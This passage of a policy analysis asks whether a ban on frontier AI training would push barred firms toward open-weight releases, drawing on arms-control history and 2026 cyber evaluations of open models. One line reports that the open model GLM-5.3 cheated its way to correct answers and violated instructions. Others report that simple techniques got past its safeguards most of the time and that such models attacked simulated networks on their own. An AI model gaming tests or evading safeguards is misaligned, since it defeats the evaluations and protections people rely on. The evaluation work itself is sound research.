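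Giommoni and colleagues point out that even a short disruption of drug supply can prevent a lot of harm, since people use less while the shortage lasts. A short burst of open releases can instead cause harm long after it ends, because people can keep copying the weights. If barred firms published strong models in the first year of a ban and then moved on to other work, those models would remain available for years afterward.

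## Substitution and the movement of experts under arms control

Arms control resembles a training ban more closely than drug enforcement does, because a government that signs a treaty usually keeps its shipyards, laboratories and budget and can lawfully build anything the treaty doesn't cover. A navy that builds cruisers because it may no longer build battleships is an example of displacement in the strict sense. Weapons specialists taking their skills to another country is closer to relocation. Governments have readily built up to treaty limits, but few weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for hostile states.

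### Cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large and very expensive battleships. They agreed to stop most of this building in the Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed with France and Italy in February 1922. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, the American plan behind the treaty left the United States with 18 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Britain with 22 and Japan with 10. The United States offered to scrap or cancel 30 of its own ships, totalling 846,000 tons.

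Cruisers were smaller, faster warships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected merchant shipping. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, set no limit on their number. Britain and France opposed such a limit, citing their colonies and long trade routes. The negotiators also had little reason to insist, since nobody was competing to build cruisers at the time. Most navies had so many small ships left over from the war that their main problem was manning them.

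By 1926, all three of the largest navies were building cruisers at the maximum size. Hall gives these figures:

| Navy | All cruisers, built and building | Total tonnage | New 10,000-ton cruisers under construction | More authorised or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

Countries would have built some of these ships even without the treaty. The United States had built no cruisers during the war and lacked modern ones. Britain had 80,000 miles of trade routes to patrol, and its naval command, the Admiralty, thought Britain needed 70 cruisers regardless of how many other countries had.

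The treaty's effect is easier to see in the size of the ships. Britain laid down 14 cruisers with 8-inch guns between 1922 and 1927, and 13 of them were 10,000 tons. Yet at a 1927 conference, British delegates defended a cruiser of about 6,000 tons with 6-inch guns as the right ship for protecting trade. They also argued that if the rules allowed 10,000 tons, every navy would treat that as the standard size, which Britain was already doing.

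How much battleship building turned into cruiser building depends on what Britain would have built without the treaty. The Admiralty had ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each, and the treaty let it build two battleships of up to 35,000 tons each instead. By that measure, the treaty stopped 4 × 48,000 − 2 × 35,000 = 122,000 tons. The 14 cruisers came to 138,300 tons, which gives a displacement rate of 113%. But John Maurer, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), writes that the British government had resigned itself to building at least eight new capital ships and perhaps twelve. If it had built twelve of the same size, the treaty stopped 506,000 tons and the rate was 27%. Both rates are too high because they attribute all the cruisers to the treaty.

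The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has suggested that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because voters and finance ministries would have stopped battleship construction anyway. Maurer disagrees, pointing out that earlier attempts at a naval agreement had failed and that several governments expected to keep building. Berkowitz also argues that the treaty spurred the development of new weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because the treaty could not have freed money for other weapons if the battleships would not have been built anyway.

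Maurer accepts that some of the rivalry shifted to cruisers, but considers the cruiser race much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced. The treaty also allowed improvements to existing ships, and the United States and Japan substantially modernised their old battleships under this provision.

The first attempt to close the gap, at the 1927 Geneva conference, failed. The United States proposed limiting itself and Britain to between 250,000 and 300,000 tons of cruisers each, but Britain's 70 ships would have needed between 462,000 and 596,000 tons, depending on the estimate. France and Italy attended only as observers. In 1926 the United States had eight large cruisers under construction or authorised, and by 1930 it planned to have 23.

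The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers. According to *First Lord Explains*, a British Official Wireless news report from that April, Britain's navy minister told Parliament that the United States would complete no more than 15 of its 23 large cruisers before 1936, with an option to have three more under construction. Japan would stop at 12, and Britain would cancel three. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits. The treaty put cruisers with guns of about 6 inches in a different category, and Japan and the United States then built big cruisers with fifteen of these guns. Japan designed its ships to take 8-inch guns later and fitted them after leaving the treaty system.

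### Warheads after SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

This mattered because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The United States eventually put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 550 of its silos, which raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding any launchers. It also fitted 31 submarines with 496 Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each, or roughly 5,000 in total.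 The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

The United States first flight-tested missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, two years before SALT I. One purpose was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but the United States continued the programme even after a separate treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, strictly limited those defences. The warhead build-up is therefore much weaker evidence of substitution than the 10,000-ton cruisers. SALT I's freeze on launchers may have made extra warheads more attractive, but most of them would probably have been added anyway.

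The two governments had discussed banning multiple warheads in 1970. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow rejected. The Soviet proposal would have allowed testing to continue, letting Moscow catch up. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so the agreement limited only what each side could easily count.

SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited both the number of multiple-warhead missiles and the warheads on each, but the US Senate never approved it. START I capped warheads directly in 1991, at 6,000 for each side under its counting rules. That was 19 years after SALT I, whereas the two naval treaties were eight years apart.

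According to the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the political scientist Hedley Bull argued that limits on big-gun warships in the 1920s had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines, and that something similar could happen if the superpowers limited only their intercontinental weapons.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The largest release of weapons experts in modern history came from the collapse of the Soviet Union, not from a treaty. Russian government funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 talk by the security analyst Deborah Yarsike Ball. Western governments worried that experts in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell their knowledge abroad.

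One response was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992. A sister centre opened in Kiev. The centres paid research grants to scientists and engineers so that they would not sell what they knew (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

Most Russian weapons specialists who left their laboratories seem to have gone into ordinary work. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few specialists had sold secrets by then, while tens of thousands had become traders and handymen. Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that, among scientists more generally, many leading figures took posts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and thousands of others gave up science.

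There were exceptions. Russian engineers helped Iran's missile programmes, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the former director of a Soviet bioweapons institute, desperate for work in 1992, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, had emigrated, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that a man who had worked for three decades at a Soviet weapons institute was suspected of helping Iran's nuclear programme, but denied it.

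Specialists could also pass on their skills without emigrating, which a count of emigrants would miss. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem increasingly involved foreigners studying at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In 1998, for example, the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

### Evidence on grants

For years, nobody tested whether the grants worked. In 2002 and 2003, Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. They wrote in a policy memo about the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (PONARS Eurasia), that they had seen no evidence that such programmes were effective. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth of the scientists would consider working in a "rogue"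 state. The Wilson Center summary gives the figure as 21% and names the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

Half the sample had received Western grants. Of these scientists, 12% would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those who had never received one. (These figures average 18.5%, so the 21% presumably has a slightly different basis.) Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had only Russian ones. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

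Ball concluded that the programmes work, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Scientists who win Western grants may already have better contacts in the West and less interest in moving to North Korea. Comparing them with people who applied and were turned down would partly address this, but only 12% of the sample, or about 70 people, were in that group. Saying one would consider a job is also very different from taking it. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The US government's ISTC programme, which had an interest in the result, funded the survey.

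*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) better separates the effect of a grant from the kind of person who gets one. In 1993, a foundation financed by George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three papers in leading journals since the start of 1988. The study compares scientists whose earliest of three recent papers appeared in 1988, who qualified, with similar scientists whose earliest appeared in 1987.

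About 26% of the scientists just inside the cutoff received a grant, compared with 11% of those just outside, where imperfect records blurred the line. Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4% of the first group were still publishing, against 49.5% of the second. If the grants caused the whole difference of 5.9 percentage points, and the share of scientists with a grant differed by 14.8 percentage points, then receiving a grant raised the chance of still publishing by 5.9 ÷ 14.8, or about 40 percentage points. Ganguli's full estimate is also 40 points. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), confirms that the grants kept scientists near the cutoff in research and more than doubled their publications.

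The effect of the grants depended on the scientists' alternatives. The grants kept many people in science outside Moscow, but Ganguli found no such effect in Moscow, where there were more jobs and other sources of funding. Grants there did reduce emigration among those who stayed in science. The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of top scientists, which raised the team leaders' emigration rate by 5.7 percentage points. Ganguli thinks the money kept their research going long enough for them to find posts abroad.

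Ganguli's study covered basic scientists, not weapons designers, and counted anyone who stopped publishing as having left science. It is still the best evidence here that a modest payment can keep experts in their field when they have few alternatives. It also suggests that such payments become less effective as alternatives improve. Arms Control Wonk reports that by 2010 Russian officials were pressing the ISTC to declare that its scientists were no longer struggling. Russia was also signalling by then that it would leave the centre.

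### The Khan network

The clearest case of weapons knowledge spreading involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a secure job in the Netherlands. In the 1970s he worked there for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. Khan took centrifuge designs and supplier information back to Pakistan and became head of its main enrichment laboratory. From the late 1980s, his network supplied designs and parts to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings for a nuclear weapon. The network collapsed after a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was intercepted in October 2003. Khan confessed on television the following February but later retracted the confession.

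A research grant would not have stopped Khan, who already had money, status and a government laboratory. The ISTC was designed for people who might sell their knowledge because they needed income. A scientist who wants wealth or influence, or who believes that more countries should have the technology, has to be restrained in some other way.

Khan's customers still had difficulty using what they bought. Libya never built a working enrichment plant, and Iran took almost two decades to get from its first purchases to enriching uranium in a cascade of centrifuges. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, recipes and equipment are also not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon, because much of the necessary skill exists only in the experience of the people who did the work.

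An open-weight model needs much less of this help. Training a strong model takes experienced people, but someone who downloads the finished weights can run them without ever meeting the team. Keeping researchers in approved jobs can therefore slow the spread of training skill, but it does nothing about models those researchers have already published. (The user might still need practical skill to act on a model's advice, just as Libya needed more than drawings.)

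### Barred firms compared with navies and weapons laboratories

The naval record suggests that barred firms would train models right up to the limit. Once the treaty allowed 10,000-ton cruisers, a navy that built smaller ones risked being outgunned, and a firm that used half its permitted computation would similarly risk falling behind its competitors. Firms would also put more work into whatever the limit didn't cover, such as better data or distillation, much as the superpowers added warheads to a fixed number of missiles.

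Negotiators can also overlook an activity because nobody is yet competing in it, as they did with cruisers in 1921. Many developers already compete in open-weight models, so negotiators of a training treaty would have less excuse for leaving them out. The effects of a delay would also be harder to reverse. Governments could cancel unfinished cruisers in 1930 and dismantle warheads after 1991, but if they restricted open releases eight years late, they couldn't recall the models that people had already downloaded.

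The evidence on experts is more encouraging, but it comes from people in desperate circumstances. A $500 grant meant a great deal to a scientist whose salary had almost disappeared. Researchers at a barred AI firm would have savings and several job offers, making them more like Ganguli's scientists in Moscow than those elsewhere in Russia. A joint project would therefore have to compete for them by offering good pay and interesting work. Most of those it didn't hire would probably find other lawful jobs, as most Soviet weapons scientists did, but some of those jobs could involve building open-weight models.

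None of these cases shows that barred firms would publish what they built. Weapons programmes rarely give away their product, because a rival who copied it would be more dangerous. A navy that built an extra cruiser kept it for its own fleet, whereas an AI firm that publishes a model gives it to everyone, including its competitors.

Governments pay for weapons with taxes, so they can keep building ships that earn nothing for as long as they fear another country. A private firm needs revenue or patient investors, so it may abandon a permitted activity that a navy would continue. Arms control is therefore a poor guide to how much a barred firm would spend on open models, though a better one to what a government outside the agreement might do if it saw the joint project as a threat.

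## How capable models trained below the limit could be

The fourth premise of the displacement argument is that the models barred firms published would be capable enough to be useful to someone planning serious harm. If firms trained up to the limit, as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, how dangerous those models could be would depend largely on how high the limit was. In 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, and at least one could carry out a simple network attack on its own. But no treaty capped their training, and their developers could learn from stronger models that anyone could query, and a ban could change both conditions.

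### Cyberattack tests in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the most detailed measurements of the gap. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from earlier months.

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while the eight hardest needed at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

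AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks without human help. In one simulation, "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the strongest hacking models.

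AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The study has several limitations, most of which AISI acknowledges. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI used fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. When a model got stuck on a network, AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The results don't carry over to other fields, such as biology, and they don't predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos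 Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided some early evidence on that last point. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it within a week of its launch. Most of the figures below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American average on ExploitBench and the finding that GLM-5.2 produced no full exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

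| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model tries to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. The score includes credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could reach 32% without ever achieving the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses.

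Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. An unreliable model can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If the true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But one success in ten runs gives only a very rough estimate of that rate, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders. Running an open model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a full-length attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Opus model.

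The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Criminals can't normally do that with a hosted model. So the gap in the ability available to criminals is probably smaller than the gap in the table, and for some attacks an open model may already be the better choice.

Open models made up much of the remaining ground within two months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits by itself. The researchers work at Anthropic, which had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first model able to build such sophisticated exploits. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that an open rival is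 dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 strong. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security company Irregular saw it succeed at multistage attacks, although it violated instructions in separate tests. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared models on an index built by the research group Epoch AI and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

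### Wider tests of ability

The gap varies more when skills other than hacking are included. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall. AISI measured a five-month gap on its narrow hacking tasks.

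In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds shorter gaps for most models using a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka counts the days between the release of its weights and the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Gap at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
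| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These five models, listed in order of release from 2024 to December 2026, show no steady trend. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended the trend in one Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December. Dborin doubted this because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured the best open model at 93 days behind.

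The choice of benchmark explains some of the disagreement. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a fixed set of benchmarks to compare models over time, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old test may be too easy to show a difference between models. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

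Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private result is probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested in Import AI (2026), based on AISI's network-attack tests, that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

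### What a ban would change

A gap in months is the time open developers need to reach a level that closed developers have already reached. It is a poor measure of how dangerous open models would be under a ban. If a joint project moved ahead for years while barred firms stayed below the limit, the gap might grow from months to years even as open models became better at helping attackers. Under the Scher agreement, which would also stop frontier development, open models might close the gap completely without surpassing today's closed models.

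The gap still gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before comparable open models arrive, which is partly why AISI measures it. A longer gap would help them only if the joint project let them use its models during that time.

How capable models could be under a ban depends first on where governments set the limit. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be twice what xAI used for Grok 4, the largest training run Luong lists for 2025. Under the higher limit, a barred firm with enough money could lawfully train a model much stronger than today's open models, and premise 4 would almost certainly be true if the firm published it.

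Under the stricter limit, barred firms would also have to compete with models that people had already downloaded. A new model might be cheaper to run, but it would add little to an attacker's abilities until it surpassed the downloaded models. How soon that happened would depend on what barred firms could still learn from frontier models and how quickly training methods improved.

### How much open models owe to distillation

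The evidence on distillation is thin. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would include plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. A model trained on those answers might do well on general tests and badly on exploits, as Kimi K3 did.

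That is a reasonable guess, but Moonshot may have put more work into programming than into hacking. CAISI also found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which it placed closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. And Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build full exploits by September, even though Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Zhipu may have distilled general programming skill from other models, but it evidently didn't need open access to Mythos Preview.

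Distillation could account for most of the recent progress in open models or for rather little of it. Measuring its contribution properly would require training the same model twice, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without. Until someone publishes such a comparison for a leading open model, any estimate of S, the harm a ban avoids by reducing spillover, is largely guesswork.

If the joint project gave the public no access, barred firms couldn't distil its models. The loss would be small at first, because they could still train on answers they had collected from older models before the ban. It would grow as their own models caught up with those older models and the answers became less useful for training.

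However, withholding access to the project's models would give customers more reason to pay for, or download, a barred firm's models, which would tend to raise the displacement rate. The Intelsat plan would avoid some of this by selling hosted access, but a barred firm could then buy access and try to distil the models, and a training limit might not prevent that.

The project could also sell access but restrict certain uses. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes measures that make Claude less helpful with some requests related to frontier AI. Such restrictions might stop a customer from using the model as an AI researcher, but they would probably do less to stop someone from collecting thousands of ordinary programming answers.

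### The effect of better training methods

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that training methods become about six times as efficient every year. In other words, reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much computation as it did a year earlier. For a fixed limit, the equivalent in today's computation after t years is

equivalent computation = limit × 6^t

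If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold each year, then after two years a firm that obeyed a limit of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would take 10^24 × 6^2 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, or 36 times the limit.

By the same arithmetic, matching DeepSeek's R1 in December 2026, 1.9 years after its release, would take about 4 × 10^24 ÷ 6^1.9, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The strict limit would forbid training another model with as much compute as R1 but would easily allow one of equal ability.

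A ban might also change the pace of research. If s is the pace relative to the recent past, the formula becomes limit × 6^(s × t). With a limit of 10^24, the results are:

| Pace of research | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast (s = 0.5) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Half as fast again (s = 1.5) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |

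After two years, the fast case gives 36 times as much as the slow one. The starting rate is also uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Over two years, these rates would raise 10^24 to between 9 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^27.

Progress would probably slow under a strict limit. Barred firms couldn't check whether a new method still worked in a very large training run. Scher and colleagues attribute past gains to better data as well as better algorithms, and the outputs of stronger models are one source of good data. The agreement they propose would also directly restrict research on algorithms.

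On the other hand, researchers who used to plan very large training runs would have a strong reason to work on getting more out of small ones. If antra is right about investors, a ban could also attract new investment. The Intelsat draft seems more likely than the Scher agreement to produce this result, because it would let barred firms run large experiments.

These rates give a rough idea of when a strict limit would stop protecting the public from stronger open models. Suppose the best open model when a ban began had taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did. If methods kept improving at an unchanged pace, barred firms could match it within the limit after about a year and a half. They would need three years at half that pace and one year at the faster pace. Before then, premise 4 would be mostly false under the strict limit, because people who wanted a capable open model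 could use an older one. The estimate assumes that better methods help equally with every skill and at every scale, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

Governments could keep lowering the limit to hold ability constant. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 after two years. It would reach 10^22, the level below which the Scher agreement requires no monitoring, after about two years and seven months. Barnett warns that if efficiency keeps improving, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small sets of chips that nobody monitors. Limits on training also don't cover the computation a model uses while it works. Increasing that computation can raise performance considerably, as AISI found with AI agents.

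### Whether firms outside could cause runaway progress

More efficient training could also undermine the ban's main purpose if barred firms used their models to automate AI research. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open-weight models, argues that this worry isn't urgent because current open models aren't intelligent enough to improve themselves and can't work for long enough to do it. danielms adds that labs behind the frontier lack the computation for the necessary training and experiments, while the leading companies' internal systems are far ahead and their lead is probably growing. danielms concludes that governments should stop frontier development and don't need to ban open models to do so.

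The point about computation is plausible because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If AI agents gave a lab ten times as many ideas but it had only enough chips to test twice as many, progress would at most double unless the agents also became better at choosing what to test.

Some evidence suggests that the leaders are pulling away. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that AI doing research probably caused most of the speedup, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic has a great deal of computing power, so we can't tell from its progress how far a lab with few chips would get.

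danielms's argument fits today's smaller labs better than it would fit a barred OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a company would still have its data centres, unless it leased them to the joint project, and could still use its last frontier model for research. A training limit caps each run but not the total. Under the Intelsat draft, a barred firm could carry out a thousand experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, using as much computation as a single run at the limit, without asking permission for any of them. The Scher agreement's monitoring and approval rules would make this much harder.

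Barnett also notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so one that could automate AI research might improve algorithms quickly without any large training run. The Intelsat draft would have inspectors check for this ability only in models above 10^27 FLOP, but better methods could eventually produce it in smaller models.

danielms is probably right about the open models of November 2026, which makes them a minor part of the frontier risk for now. Misuse doesn't depend on self-improvement, though. GLM-5.3 can already build working exploits for anyone who downloads it.

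## Who gains from additional open-weight releases

The fifth premise of the displacement argument is that displaced models add more misuse than the ban prevents. Whether this is true depends on how much more capable those models are than what people already have, and on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from the added capability. GLM-5.3 is already available to download, so a barred firm that released a model equally good at hacking would change little.

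### Why the strongest release matters most

The number of open releases after a ban is a poor guide to the harm they do. Suppose the best open model so far scores 50 out of 100 on a test of how much it helps an attacker. Twenty new models that score 50 or less would add almost no risk, because attackers could already use the old one. A single model that scores 60 would immediately give every attacker ten points more help.

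A new open-weight model that is no more capable than existing ones can still add risk if it is easier to run. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3, so few people who download it can run it on their own machines. A barred firm that released an equally capable model small enough to run on one chip would remove that barrier.

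OpenAI applied roughly this standard to gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares it with three models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba that people could already download. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be more harmful but left the other models unmodified, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives, and a comparison made on release day can miss abilities that users add later. It is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

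### Commey's model

Commey divides potential users of a model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and maintainers who protect software.

If a developer withholds a model, each group eventually finds an adequate substitute at its own rate, λ, with an average wait of 1/λ years. The chance that a group has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). An open release raises that chance to 1. If the model is worth q units of capability to the group, release adds

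expected gain after t years = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates give these results:

| Group | λ | Average wait | Gain at one year | Gain at three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q | 0.06q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q | 0.12q |
| Opportunistic adversaries | near 0 | very long | nearly q | nearly q |

After a year, sophisticated adversaries would have a 61% chance of holding a substitute anyway, so release makes a difference only in the other 39% of cases. Defenders are slower to find a substitute, so they gain more from release. In the baseline, the model is also slightly more useful to sophisticated adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95), which narrows the difference. The resulting gains are 0.43 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

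Release may do net harm despite the defenders' larger gain, because opportunists gain the most. Suppose q is the same for everyone, and a unit of capability lets a sophisticated adversary do as much damage as it lets defenders prevent. Defenders then gain 0.11q more than sophisticated adversaries do. Opportunists gain almost a full q, so release does net harm if they do more than about 11% as much damage per unit as a sophisticated adversary. Any lasting harm from being unable to recall the weights would lower that threshold.

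The ranking can also reverse if defenders already find substitutes quickly. In one of Commey's examples, the substitution rate λ is 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders.

Commey uses a fuller version to compare four policies. With the baseline numbers, giving selected defenders early access before a public release does best, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Permanent hosted access comes third, and release with minimal restrictions comes last. Immediate release with safeguards ranks first in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and hosted access in 18.3%. When Commey widens the range of assumptions, these figures become 33.4% and 32.3%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions the analyst considers reasonable.

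None of the model's rates comes from data. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or not, although an open-weight model might be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. It assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove built-in safeguards. It also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. This is a poor fit for displacement, because another lab's open release gives all three groups a substitute on the same day.

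### What this means for displaced releases

If an equally capable open model already exists, another release adds almost nothing for attackers or defenders, because both can already use the existing one. This would be true of most releases prompted by a strict limit in its early years, when barred firms couldn't yet match the best models already in circulation.

If a displaced release does set a new record, its effect depends on how soon someone else would have published an equally good model. Commey's rate for opportunists, a λ of nearly zero, fits the case where nobody else would have. If other labs would have published one within six months on average, λ is 2, and the release adds only 0.14q after a year. Open models trailed the closed frontier by months in 2026, so the higher rate is probably closer to current conditions.

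A ban might lower these rates by slowing the labs that would otherwise have caught up, which would make strong open releases rarer but increase the gain from each one. Halving the baseline rates would raise the one-year gain from 0.39q to 0.62q for sophisticated adversaries and from 0.50q to 0.70q for defenders.

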